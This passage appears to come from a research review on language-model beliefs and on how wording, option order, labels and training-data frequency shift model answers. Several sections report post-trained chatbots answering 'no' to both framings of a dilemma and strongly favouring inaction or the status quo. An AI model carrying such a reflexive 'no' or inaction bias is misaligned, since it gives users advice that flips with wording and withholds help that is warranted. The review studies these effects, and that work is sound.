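All four standards are matters of degree, since people aren't perfectly coherent either. Under the second standard, coherence, "The cup is to the right of the dog" should have the same mark as "The dog is to the left of the cup". A model could meet that standard and still give contradictory answers if something went wrong between the mark and the answer, and it would then do worse on use. In the apple-counting experiment, for example, the same internal value came before two different answers. The answers alone would not have shown whether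 coherence or use had failed.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that anyone can find stable beliefs in a language model from its behaviour alone. Economists can learn a person's beliefs by paying them in a way that rewards honest reports. In one scheme, the person states a probability x that a statement is true, then receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it is true and 1 − x² dollars if it is false. Someone who is 70% confident in the statement earns 79 cents on average by saying 70%, but only 70 cents by claiming to be certain. A language model can't receive the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about being paid.

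Researchers can, however, test whether a model uses a pattern of internal activity by changing that pattern. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine an experimenter who pushes the pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward false, then checks whether the model now recommends taking a newspaper out into the rain instead of an umbrella.

None of the standards is enough alone. In earlier work, the same two philosophers examined probes that had been more than 80% accurate on common facts. Accuracy fell to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France". Coherence is not enough either, they argue, because a pattern that marked what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as one that marked what is true. This is much the same problem as with the lookup table, except that the pattern is inside the model.

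Uniformity is relevant to the fourth view. According to Herrmann and Levinstein, a model that tracks truth differently for each subject has beliefs in some sense, but no single belief-like representation. They see weak evidence that current models are not uniform enough, and the finding that truth-related directions differ between sets of questions also suggests this. They include uniformity as a standard partly for practical reasons, since researchers could hardly use a pattern they had to find again for every sentence.

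### Why internal evidence needs behaviour

Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, warn against the opposite extreme of relying only on probes. A pattern that met all four standards might still not be a belief. People sometimes accept a claim for practical purposes without believing it, as a lawyer might act on the assumption that a client is innocent. Like belief, acceptance guides behaviour and has to be fairly coherent, but it changes with what is at stake, while belief responds to evidence and stays the same across contexts. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse to tell the two apart, and that researchers have to vary the stakes and the evidence and watch what the model does.

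It matters little to the dispute about mirroring whether a model believes or merely accepts that Canberra is the capital, since either would require it to represent the claim. A more important possibility they raise is that a model's beliefs are fragmented, with different contexts bringing out different ones, as on the fourth view. A probe tested in a single context would miss this.

They support their case with an example from neuroscience. Weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields to avoid jamming each other. Scientists first studied this by applying signals to the whole fish. Only after observing how the fish catch prey did they realize that such signals come mainly from other fish, while signals from prey reach only a small area of the body. When they applied signals to small areas, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. Full access to the fish's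 nervous system would not have shown them which signals to try.

Friedman and Duede recommend what philosophers of science call severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Asking a question in two wordings is not a severe test of the hypothesis that a model only reproduces text, because a model with a shared representation would often change its answer too (70% of the time in the invented example).

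Friedman and Duede cite a more varied test by Geng and colleagues (2025), who asked models for their views on matters such as banning single-use plastics, then had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede think this is useful to know, whether or not models have beliefs.

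The agreement between the model's stated view and its choice of utensils is more informative than a pair of conflicting answers. But the two could agree without depending on a shared internal state if the text in the conversation influenced each separately. Researchers could check this by altering the internal activity behind the stated view, as in the proposed test with the two cities' populations, and seeing whether the choice of utensils changed too.

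## Do models react to wording as people do?

If a language model mirrors what people write, rewording a question should move its answers in the same direction as people's, and by about as much. The premise, as Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) state it in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, is that models tend to reproduce the patterns of word usage that recur most often in their training text. Survey researchers have spent decades measuring how wording affects people's answers, so there is plenty of human evidence to compare models with.

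### How wording affects people in surveys

One well-known effect is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement whatever it says. People are more likely to call the weather good if asked "Is the weather good?" than if asked "Is the weather good or bad?" Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, cites an estimate of around 10% for the size of this effect.

Another wording effect is the allow/forbid asymmetry. "Should the government allow this?" and "Should the government forbid this?" call for the same decision, but people are more likely to say that something should not be allowed than that it should be forbidden.

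People who read a list of options tend to favour those near the top, while people who hear it read aloud tend to favour the last ones. Adding a middle option draws answers toward the centre of a scale, and removing "don't know" leads undecided people to choose another answer. Typing errors, however, hardly affect people's answers.

### The first broad comparison

In 2023 Lindia Tjuatja and colleagues tested nine models for all five of these effects. They paired survey questions with modified versions, making 2,578 pairs. For each pair they measured how much more often a model gave the answer that the human effect would favour, then checked whether the average change differed from zero. They also tried changes that people ignore, such as typing errors and swapped letters. A model that responded like a person would change its answers only in response to the first kind of change.

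No model matched people on all five effects, and every model reacted to the typing errors. Partial matches are weak evidence of similarity, because a model whose answers moved in random directions would match people on two or three of the five effects. Models trained on human judgments of their answers were generally the least like people.

Braun points out that the test of acquiescence used only 176 questions, and that it turned them into yes-or-no questions by adding negative phrases such as "wouldn't you say", which can make a "yes" ambiguous. The models tested were from the Llama 2 and GPT-3 generation.

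### The order and labels of the options

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) ran a larger test on newer models. They asked nine post-trained models questions from the World Values Survey in more than 167,000 simulated interviews, changing the question, the answer options or both.

All nine models favoured whichever option came last. Each option kept its number when the researchers reversed the list, so the effect came from position, not the label. Llama-3.1-8B chose one answer over 2,000% more often, or more than 21 times as often, when that answer was last instead of first. The model must therefore have chosen it less than 5% of the time when it was first.

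Whether this is human-like depends on which people we compare the models with. Respondents in telephone surveys favour the last option, but people who read a questionnaire tend to favour the first, and a model also receives the question as text. The telephone effect is usually explained by the last option being the easiest to remember, which doesn't obviously apply to a program that has the whole list available when it answers.

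The other effects were less consistent. Llama-70B, Gemini and Mistral moved toward the centre when a middle option was available, as people do, while smaller models did so inconsistently or not at all. Removing the "don't know" option produced no consistent human-like effect. Adding "This is very important to my research!" slightly reduced refusals in some of the larger models but increased them in Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-6B.

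The order and labels of answer options can also make a model appear to have an opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models questions from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey. The models' answers depended mainly on order and labels. For example, they favored the option labeled "A". Once the researchers randomized the order, the models chose among the options almost evenly, regardless of model size or training data.

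Random answers can mislead anyone who asks which social group a model resembles. Suppose one group splits 50–50 on a question and another splits 90–10. A model that picks at random will match the first group much more closely, even though its answers reflect no opinion. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models consistently seemed to represent the groups whose answers were closest to an even split.

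In the Moral Machine experiment, people decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Kazuhiro Takemoto gave such scenarios to several models and reported that their preferences partly matched people's. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated Takemoto's work and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" often reversed a model's preferences.

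They also found that the scenarios did not split each type of victim evenly between the two labels. If "Case 1" was the outcome in which the older people died in 60% of scenarios, a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving the young. With balanced scenarios, some models showed no significant preference on several of the traits. When a scenario had a clear right answer, the models were highly accurate under all the prompt variations, so the labels mattered most when a scenario had no clear right answer.

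### "No" to both questions

*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared people with GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the post-trained Llama 3.1 on the same dilemmas. In two of the experiments, with 474 and 491 people, the researchers worded each dilemma in logically equivalent ways, so that the same decision required a "yes" in some versions and a "no" in others.

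404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who needs help while you are on an important call. The question can be whether you leave the meeting to help, or whether you stay in the meeting rather than help. Most of the models tended to say "no" to either wording, so their advice could reverse when the question was reworded. On everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit, the average gap between the two wordings was 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 points for the four models.

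This is the opposite of acquiescence, at least on the surface. But other wordings make models more likely to say "yes". In *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency*, Takayama, Ohagi and colleagues (2026) reworded yes-or-no questions with synonyms, antonyms, phrases that seek agreement, and stronger phrases of the same kind. Many models said "yes" more often when the question sought agreement, as one would expect of people. The model in the small claims case went wrong in the same way when asked "This is not a courts question, correct?"

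Antonyms caused particular trouble. If a library opens on Sundays, the answer to "Is the library open on Sundays?" is "yes", and the answer to "Is the library closed on Sundays?" is "no". To stay consistent, a model can repeat its "yes" or "no" when a word in the question is replaced with a synonym, but has to switch when the word is replaced with an antonym. A model that leans toward either answer will tend to get one of the two questions wrong.

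### Separating the judgment from the form of the answer

Two "no" answers could come from a bias against the word "yes", a bias toward the option printed last, or a tendency not to endorse anything. Huang designed an experiment to distinguish these causes, using 20 established moral dilemmas and ten recent models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang ran some models with several amounts of reasoning, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million trials.

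Each dilemma has two courses of action. One follows from weighing costs and benefits, such as breaking a promise to save several lives, and the other follows a moral rule. Let p₊ be the probability that the model chooses the cost–benefit course when doing so takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

Here z estimates the model's stance, and b measures the response-form effect, in this case the model's preference for one answer word over the other. Both run from −1 to 1. A positive z means the model favours the cost–benefit course, and a positive b means it favours the word "yes".

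Suppose a model says "yes" 90% of the time when asked whether it approves of breaking the promise, but says "no" only 30% of the time when asked whether it opposes breaking it. The model then leans slightly toward breaking the promise (z = 0.9 + 0.3 − 1 = 0.2) and strongly toward saying "yes" (b = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6). Someone who asked only the first question would think the model firmly favoured breaking the promise, while someone who asked only the second would think it was opposed. A model with the same stance and no form effect would favour breaking the promise 60% of the time under both questions.

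To separate the word from its position, Huang ran the questions with "yes" printed first and again with "no" printed first:

word effect = (b with "yes" first + b with "no" first) / 2

position effect = (b with "yes" first − b with "no" first) / 2

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest overall effect, with b = −0.91 when "yes" was printed first. This combined a word effect of −0.70, toward "no", and a position effect of −0.21, toward the last option. If "no" were printed first, the two effects would partly cancel, and b would be −0.49.

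Because "yes" is also the affirmative verdict in a yes-or-no question, Huang repeated the questions with neutral labels such as A and B, switching which letter stood for which verdict and which came first. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no preference between the verdicts (+0.04), so its bias came from the word and the position. GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning looked balanced on yes-or-no questions, with a word effect of −0.03, but with neutral labels it had a bias of +0.42 toward the affirmative verdict. In ordinary yes-or-no questions, a bias against the word "yes" probably cancels this out.

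The effects differed in kind and direction between models. Both Gemini configurations leaned toward the first option in the yes-or-no questions, while every sizeable position effect among the Claude models was toward the last option. All 23 configurations had at least one form effect whose confidence interval excluded zero, and newer models were not reliably less affected than older ones. These differences are hard to explain by a single set of human habits, though the models may have learned from different mixtures of text.

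### A stable stance beside large form effects

Huang also measured each model's stance without asking for a yes or no. The models rated how acceptable each course was, under 24 conditions that varied the scale, its direction and the wording. The stance was the difference between the average ratings of the two courses:

θ = acceptability of the cost–benefit course − acceptability of the rule-following course

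This scale also runs from −1 to 1. A model's stance on a dilemma varied by only about 0.10 to 0.21 between equivalent forms, compared with form effects of up to 0.9 in the yes-or-no questions.

In a third version, the models stated their decisions in their own words, and a separate model judged which course they had chosen in each reply. Judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the replies and disagreed only about whether a reply committed to either course. For the median configuration, the stance in these free replies had a correlation of 0.87 with both the ratings and the stance calculated from the balanced yes-or-no questions.

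The form effects were strongest where a model was nearly undecided. Huang describes this with a curve that turns a stance into a probability:

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s))

p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Here m is the strength of the pull, and s is how gradually the model moves from rejecting a course to choosing it. In an invented case with m = 0.3 and s = 0.2, a stance of zero gives a p₊ of 82% and a p₋ of 18%, so the answer usually depends on the form of the question. At a stance of 0.9, both probabilities are above 95%, and the pull makes almost no difference. A model can therefore look consistent either because it is robust or because the test contains few questions on which its stance is near zero.

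Reasoning before answering reduced some of the effects. It moved Sonnet 4.5's overall b closer to zero by 0.70 and roughly halved GPT-5.6-Luna's pull toward the affirmative verdict. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, maximum reasoning almost removed the position effect but left the word effect in place.

These results fit the view that a model has one stored judgment and an unreliable readout, but they are only behavioural evidence. The dilemmas are well known, so the models' training data probably includes many discussions of them, and a model that reproduced the balance of opinion in those discussions would have a steady stance too. The statistics also rest on at most 18 dilemmas per comparison, however many times the models answered them. Still, a pair of contradictory answers doesn't show that a model has no stance, since these models had a steady stance and contradicted themselves anyway.

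### Agreeing and disagreeing with the same clause

Huang's two formulas also help explain an earlier result in which models seem to differ from people. Braun asked five models about legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral question offered two answers, such as whether a contract clause was valid or void. Braun also asked "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?"

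In English, all five models answered "no" to the first two of these yes-or-no versions more often than they had chosen "void" or its equivalent in the neutral version. Four of the five also answered "no" to the "disagree" version more often than that baseline. Braun concluded that the models tended to answer "no" whatever it meant, unlike people, who tend to agree. The results in German and Polish showed no clear pattern.

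The comparison for the "disagree" version uses the wrong baseline. Someone who answers "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" thinks the clause is valid. Llama-3.1-8B chose "valid" or its equivalent 2,915 times out of 3,394 in the neutral version, so a consistent model would have answered "no" to the "disagree" version 2,915 times. It did so only 1,390 times. The other four models also answered "no" less often than their neutral answers implied.

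Applying Huang's formulas to Braun's English counts gives these results:

| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree?" | Stance (z) | Pull toward "yes" (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | −0.37 | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +0.23 | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | −0.54 | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.15 | −0.02 |

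Four of the models answered "yes" more often than consistent answering would allow, and GPT-4o was close to balanced. This looks more like human acquiescence than its opposite. However, the instructions always listed "Yes" before "No", so the models may have favored the first option rather than agreement. The counts also pool seven tasks, which could hide opposite effects in different tasks.

Braun's neutral question has a similar problem because it usually named the "valid" answer first. A preference for first options would have raised the number of "valid" answers and made the later "no" answers look excessive. The experiment still shows that the wording changed the models' answers a great deal, but the evidence for a distinctive bias toward "no" comes from Cheung and colleagues and from some of the models in Huang's study.

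Another of Braun's comparisons supports the result on agreement-seeking phrases. In English, all five models answered "no" less often when the question began "Don't you agree" than when it began "Do you agree".

### Leaving things as they are

Models resemble people more closely in their preference for inaction. People often judge harm caused by doing something more severely than the same harm caused by doing nothing, which psychologists call omission bias. Cheung and colleagues compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on moral dilemmas and found the bias in both, but it was stronger in the models.

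In choices between self-interest and the common good, the models' answers depended more than people's on whether the altruistic option required action. According to 404 Media, people chose that option about half the time, whether or not they had to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were.

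Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo found a related effect in chatbots' advice about climate policy, described in ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026). In one pair of prompts, a political staffer asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would reduce the emissions they save by 1%. The chatbot advises against it. When the pause is already policy and the staffer asks about repealing it, the same chatbot advises keeping it.

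The researchers wrote 24 scenarios of this kind and varied the size of the cost from 1% to 100%. They presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one, which made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the plan already existed and 34% when it was new. Differences between the chatbots accounted for only 6.2% of the variation.

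News reports emphasized a larger number. DeWeerdt (2026), in *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action*, reported that the models were 7.5 times more likely to advise staying the course. The 7.5 is a ratio of odds, while the rate of such advice only doubled. The odds calculated from the two averages, 0.70/0.30 and 0.34/0.66, differ by a factor of just 4.5, so the 7.5 presumably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios.

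People show the same tendency. *Status Quo Bias Impedes Active Travel Policy* (2023) reports an experiment in which a large national sample rated a town layout that put walking and cycling ahead of driving. People who read that the layout was planned rated it lower than those who read that it was already in place. This difference was larger than the effect of being a cyclist or a regular driver.

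Models and people move in the same direction here, but this is weaker evidence of mirroring than it seems. Whether a policy already exists is a fact about the situation, and repealing one can cause problems, so the two versions are not paraphrases. A sensible adviser who had never read a human opinion might also treat them differently. In the turbine example, "no" is the cautious answer both times, so a bias toward answering "no" would produce the same result. The University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026) describes models having to say "yes" to endorse plans already in place. If that description is accurate, a bias toward "no" can't explain all the results.

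The chatbots' suggestions for recipes and home heating showed no strong sign of the effect. The chatbots were 4.1 times more likely to suggest an electric car to users whose old car was electric, but the researchers call that result tentative.

### What a mismatch with people counts against

Someone who wants to replace survey respondents with a chatbot has good reason to worry about these results. Whether they also count against the idea that models mirror their training text is less clear, because a survey and a collection of text are different things. Let each term below stand for how far the share of "yes" answers moves when a question is reworded:

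chatbot − survey = (chatbot − base model) + (base model − training text) + (training text − survey)

A chatbot can react to a rewording very differently from survey respondents even if its base model closely matches the training text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rewording raises the share of "yes" answers by 10 percentage points in a survey, 3 in the training text and 2 in the base model, but lowers it by 15 in the finished chatbot. The chatbot then differs from the survey by 25 points. Post-training accounts for 17 of them, the difference between the text and the survey for 7, and the base model's failure to match the text for only the remaining 1.

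The last bracket could easily be large. Surveys include people who would never write about the subject, while forum replies come from people who care enough to post. Much of the text that contains questions with lettered options comes from exams, where answers are meant to be correct rather than typical. Even the models' reaction to typing errors, which seems so unlike people's, may be what a good predictor of text should produce. A survey respondent who sees "imporcant" reads "important" and answers as before. But in ordinary text, a misspelled question is more likely to come from a hurried forum post than from a printed questionnaire, so the reply is likely to differ too.

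Consistent with this explanation, Rupprecht and colleagues found that swapping letters within words disturbed the models less than replacing letters with random ones. They suggest that swapped letters may be more common in training data. But familiar errors are also easier to decode, so a model that recovered the intended words would probably show the same difference.

In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, the chatbot, and Centaur, which other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, reports that the chatbot had strong biases toward inaction and toward "no", while the base model and Centaur did not. For this family of models, the most striking difference from people seems to have come from post-training. Centaur also had further training,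 so the cause must be what the chatbot was trained on rather than further training itself.

A base model without a bias toward "no" does not necessarily answer as people do. A model that ignored the dilemma and said "yes" half the time would have a b and a z of zero. To show that a base model matches people, researchers would have to compare its stance with theirs, as well as its form effects.

Larger comparisons also point to post-training. A study by Binz and colleagues, reported by The Decoder in June 2026, found that turning models into helpful assistants made them worse at simulating human behaviour. Centaur matched people much better, even on new tasks. Telling a model about the person it was simulating, such as their age, made almost no difference to how well it predicted their behaviour. This is some evidence against the view that wording affects answers by changing who the model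 represents as speaking, although describing a respondent is a different cue from rewording a question.

Post-training can't be the whole explanation. Takayama and colleagues found that some of the tendencies in models' answers to their yes-or-no questions were already present in pretrained models, and that post-training did not fully remove them. Models could easily have learned from text to say "yes" more readily to a question that seeks agreement, since people who write "isn't it?" usually get a "yes". Trouble with antonyms is harder to trace to human writing, because people who know that a library is open on Sundays seldom say that it is closed.

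The mismatches are therefore strongest as evidence against the assumption that a chatbot's inconsistencies reflect human ones. People rarely answer "no" to both questions about the roommate, so when a chatbot does, post-training is a likelier source than anything people wrote. The mismatches are much weaker evidence against the idea that base models match the distribution of their training text, because none of these experiments measured how answers shift with wording in that text.

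## Does consistency depend on the text a model was trained on?

If a model reproduces text tied to the wording of a question, it should answer more reliably when it has seen that wording in training. The easiest check is to reword well-known test questions and see whether accuracy falls. Better tests compare wordings that researchers know were in the training text with wordings that were not, and in the best ones the researchers wrote the training text themselves.

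### Rewording questions that models may have memorized

*LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) tested Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B on 599 school science questions from the ARC benchmark. Each model answered every question once as written and once as paraphrased by the other model, with the answer options unchanged. Accuracy was 6 to 10 percentage points lower on the paraphrases. Mistral had the largest drop, from 84% to 74% on the easier questions.

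Navarro Carranza suggests that the models may have partly memorized the benchmark, but did not check whether the questions were in their training data. The automatic checks on the paraphrases tested only that the new text was long enough and differed from the original, and some paraphrases added or left out information. Losing a familiar wording would not explain why a minority of answers changed from wrong to right.

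*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six larger models on 100 MMLU questions from six subjects. GPT-4o wrote a paraphrase of each question and an "indirect" version that described the main subject instead of naming it. An indirect question might mention the French emperor who lost at Waterloo instead of Napoleon.

| Model | Original | Paraphrase | Indirect version |
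|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.8% | 67.7% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.9% | 46.9% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 29.2% | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 67.7% | 57.3% | 61.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 77.1% | 63.5% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 83.3% | 69.8% | 68.8% |
| Average | 61.5% | 56.4% | 54.5% |

The average drop was 5.1 points for paraphrases and 7.0 for indirect versions. The second figure is uncertain because a breakdown of the same results by subject gives an average of 66.0% on the original questions instead of 61.5%. GPT-4o gained 8.9 points on the paraphrases, perhaps because it had written them. Navarro Carranza had each model answer the other's paraphrases to avoid this problem. DeepSeek-R1's 29% is close to the 25% expected from guessing, so the scoring program may have misread its replies.

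Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the drops to memorized wording. As evidence, they hid one word in each of 513 MMLU questions and asked six models to supply it. Five of the models gave the exact word 50% to 62% of the time. The researchers compare this with the chance that a word picked at random would be correct, about 0.002%. But a language model can often predict a missing word in a sentence it has never seen, because pretraining teaches it to predict words. A fair comparison would use the models' results on new questions of the same kind.

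The drops in accuracy need the same comparison. Rewording can also make a question clumsier, add a step (working out that the emperor is Napoleon) or shift its meaning, and it does so for new questions as well. Researchers could therefore estimate the effect of memorized wording as

effect of familiar wording = drop on questions seen in training − drop on similar new questions

If rewording lowered accuracy by 8 points on the seen questions and 6 points on the new ones, only 2 points would be due to familiarity. Neither study included new questions, so their drops could come entirely from harder rewordings.

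A model that passes a paraphrase test may still have memorized the answers. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) cites evidence that rephrased benchmark questions in the training data can also affect scores. A model trained on many wordings of a question might give the memorized answer to any of them.

### Sentences that models had and had not seen

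Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025), in *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, directly compared seen and unseen text. They collected sentences from medical abstracts and asked models whether each one claimed a direct cause, a conditional cause, a correlation or no relationship. Some sentences came from abstracts in The Pile, a public collection of training text, and the rest from abstracts published after the models' training had ended. Each sentence had five paraphrases.

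The seven models were small (1.4 to 12 billion parameters). Six had trained on The Pile, and their accuracy on seen and unseen sentences differed by less than 1.5 percentage points. They were also no more consistent across paraphrases of the seen sentences than of the unseen ones. The correlation between the probabilities they gave the answers under different wordings was below 0.2 for both. The most consistent model, Qwen-7B, had a correlation above 0.7, although it was the only one not trained on The Pile.

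In a second task, the models answered a question about a sentence by choosing from the original sentence and paraphrases of it. The models trained on The Pile chose the original 24.8% of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing.

These results are only weak evidence against the prediction. The six models were right 17.5% to 25.1% of the time on the first task, where guessing would give 25%. A model that cannot do a task at all is unlikely to do it better on familiar sentences. A model can also read a sentence without memorizing it, and Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues cite research suggesting that reliable memorization takes more than 100 repetitions. It is still unknown whether a larger model that could do the task would answer more consistently when the wording is familiar.

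### Common and rare text

Even when a model has not memorized a passage, its training text can affect its answers by making some words and sentences more probable than others. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that language models would be sensitive to the probability of the answer even on tasks with one correct result, such as forming an acronym. It predicted that they would be less sensitive to the probability of the question.

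McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, tested OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. One task was to decode messages in which every letter had been shifted a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Although the decoding procedure was the same in both cases, the model was right 92% of the time when the decoded message was very probable text and 47% when it was very improbable.

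The model can hardly have copied the improbable messages it decoded correctly. It seems to combine a real procedure with expectations about what people write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that its work on the letters favours an odd message over an ordinary one by 4 to 1, but the ordinary message is ten times as common in text. Multiplying the odds gives

4/1 × 1/10 = 0.4

The model then gives the ordinary message, even though its work on the letters pointed to the right one. People make the same kind of mistake when they read bad handwriting.

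How common the task was mattered less for o1-preview than for earlier models. Forming an acronym from the second letters of words is much rarer in text than using the first letters, but o1-preview was right 99.9% of the time on the rare version and 100% on the common one, though it used far more reasoning tokens on the rare version. But when McCoy and colleagues made a sorting task harder by using only words that began with "i", the model did better at alphabetical order than at the rarer reverse alphabetical order.

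These experiments vary the answer or the task. For prompt sensitivity, the more relevant question is whether a commoner wording of the same question helps. Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026), in *Adam's Law*, tested this on 738 school mathematics questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote 20 paraphrases of each, and the researchers kept the one with the commonest words and the one with the rarest. They dropped a question if any of three human annotators doubted that the versions meant the same. They calculated how common a sentence was from the frequencies of its K words:

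sentence frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × f_K)^(1/K)

In a sentence of four words, replacing one word with another that is 100 times rarer divides this figure by 100^(1/4), or about 3.2.

| Model | Rarer wording | Commoner wording |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

The gain of about eight points fits the prediction that familiar wording helps. But Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to use "less common, more complex words" in one set of paraphrases and "more common, simpler words" in the other, so the rarer versions were probably also harder to read. They took word frequencies from outside collections of text, not the models' own training data, and the frequencies ignore word order. They also report that whenever a model answered the rarer version correctly, it answered the more common one correctly too. This is surprising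 because other paraphrase experiments found changes in both directions.

The effect of rare words can also depend on how researchers measure a model's answer. *FreqBLiMP* (2026) tests whether models can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. For one construction with "there", accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 88.5% with common words to 76.1% with the rarest. When the researchers instead used the probabilities the models assigned to the sentences, accuracy rose slightly, from 86.0% to 88.6%. The two sets of averages come from slightly different groups of models, but they suggest that rare words affected the yes-or-no answers more than the models' grasp of the grammar. On some other constructions, such as certain passives, accuracy fell on both measures.

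There is some evidence that common phrases get their own representations. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) reports that models represent "up" differently when it belongs to a frequent combination of a verb and "up", as if they stored the phrase partly as a single unit. Replacing such a phrase with less common words could therefore change a model's internal activity without changing the meaning.

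### How often the training text states a fact

A fact can appear often in the training text even if no single wording of it does. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) tracked OLMo, a model whose training data is public, through six stages of training. The more often a fact appeared in the data, the more likely the model was to recall it, both within individual languages and across all of them. This relationship appeared early in training.

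A look-up table would also do best on facts it had seen many times. But frequency affects how a model stores a fact as well as whether it can recall it, according to Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied 25 kinds of fact, such as countries and their capitals. For each kind, they tested whether one simple formula could approximate the model's step from subject to answer:

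o ≈ W × s + b

For the instruments that musicians play, s is the model's internal pattern for a musician, such as Miles Davis, and o is the pattern for their instrument, here the trumpet. W and b must be the same for every musician. The researchers estimated them from eight examples, then used the formula to edit the pattern for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". The more often such edits worked, the better the formula described what the model was doing.

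The success of the edits correlated more strongly with how often the subject and answer appeared together in the training text (0.82) than with how often the subject appeared at all (0.66). The edits almost always worked once pairs of a given kind had appeared together about 1,000 times on average for the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, or about 4,000 times for the 1-billion-parameter version. It made no difference whether the model reached that number early or late in training.

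Merullo and colleagues counted every stretch of text that contained both names, whatever it said about them. They therefore linked the simple representation to how often the two names appear together in the training data, not to how often one sentence is repeated. This is a correlation, though, and common facts also tend to appear in more varied sentences, so variety could be part of the cause.

How often a person or thing appears in the pretraining data can also make a model's answers inconsistent. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) links this frequency to models' unequal treatment of logically equivalent facts. This unequal treatment is related to the reversal curse, in which a model learns a fact in only one direction.

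### Tracing answers back to documents

Ruis and colleagues tried to find out which documents a model relies on for a particular answer. They studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using a sample of 5 million documents from the models' pretraining data. For each document they estimated

influence = log P(answer | document in training) − log P(answer | document left out)

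A score of 1 means that the document makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely. Retraining the model without each document would take far too much computation, so the researchers approximated the effect mathematically. They checked the method on a smaller scale by removing the documents it ranked highest from a set of fine-tuning data and training again. Accuracy fell much more than when they removed the same number of documents at random.

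They compared 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, with 40 simple mathematical ones, such as (7 − 4) × 7. The answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions in the smaller model and 30% in the larger. For the mathematical questions it almost never did, even when the answer was somewhere in the sample.

For math questions, the influential documents often showed how to solve that type of problem. A document that helped with one slope calculation also tended to help with others that used different numbers, whereas each factual question depended on a mostly different set of documents. So the models seem to have learned a general method for the calculations, while their factual answers depended more on particular texts.

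If factual answers depend on fewer documents, they may also depend more on wording. This would fit the earlier paraphrase results, in which GPT-4.1's answers were less consistent on obscure facts than on mathematics. But Ruis and colleagues did not reword their questions, and a document can strongly influence an answer without the model storing its text. They also sampled only part of the pretraining data, so they may have missed the documents that mattered most for some facts.

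Training data can help even when it contains no facts to repeat. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models learned language, code and mathematics better after first training on abstract, structured data without real-world content. This data gave the models nothing to copy into later answers, so training on it must have changed how they process text.

### Invented biographies

The clearest evidence about varied wording comes from models trained entirely on text that researchers created for the experiment. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. A program wrote a six-sentence biography for each person, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates.

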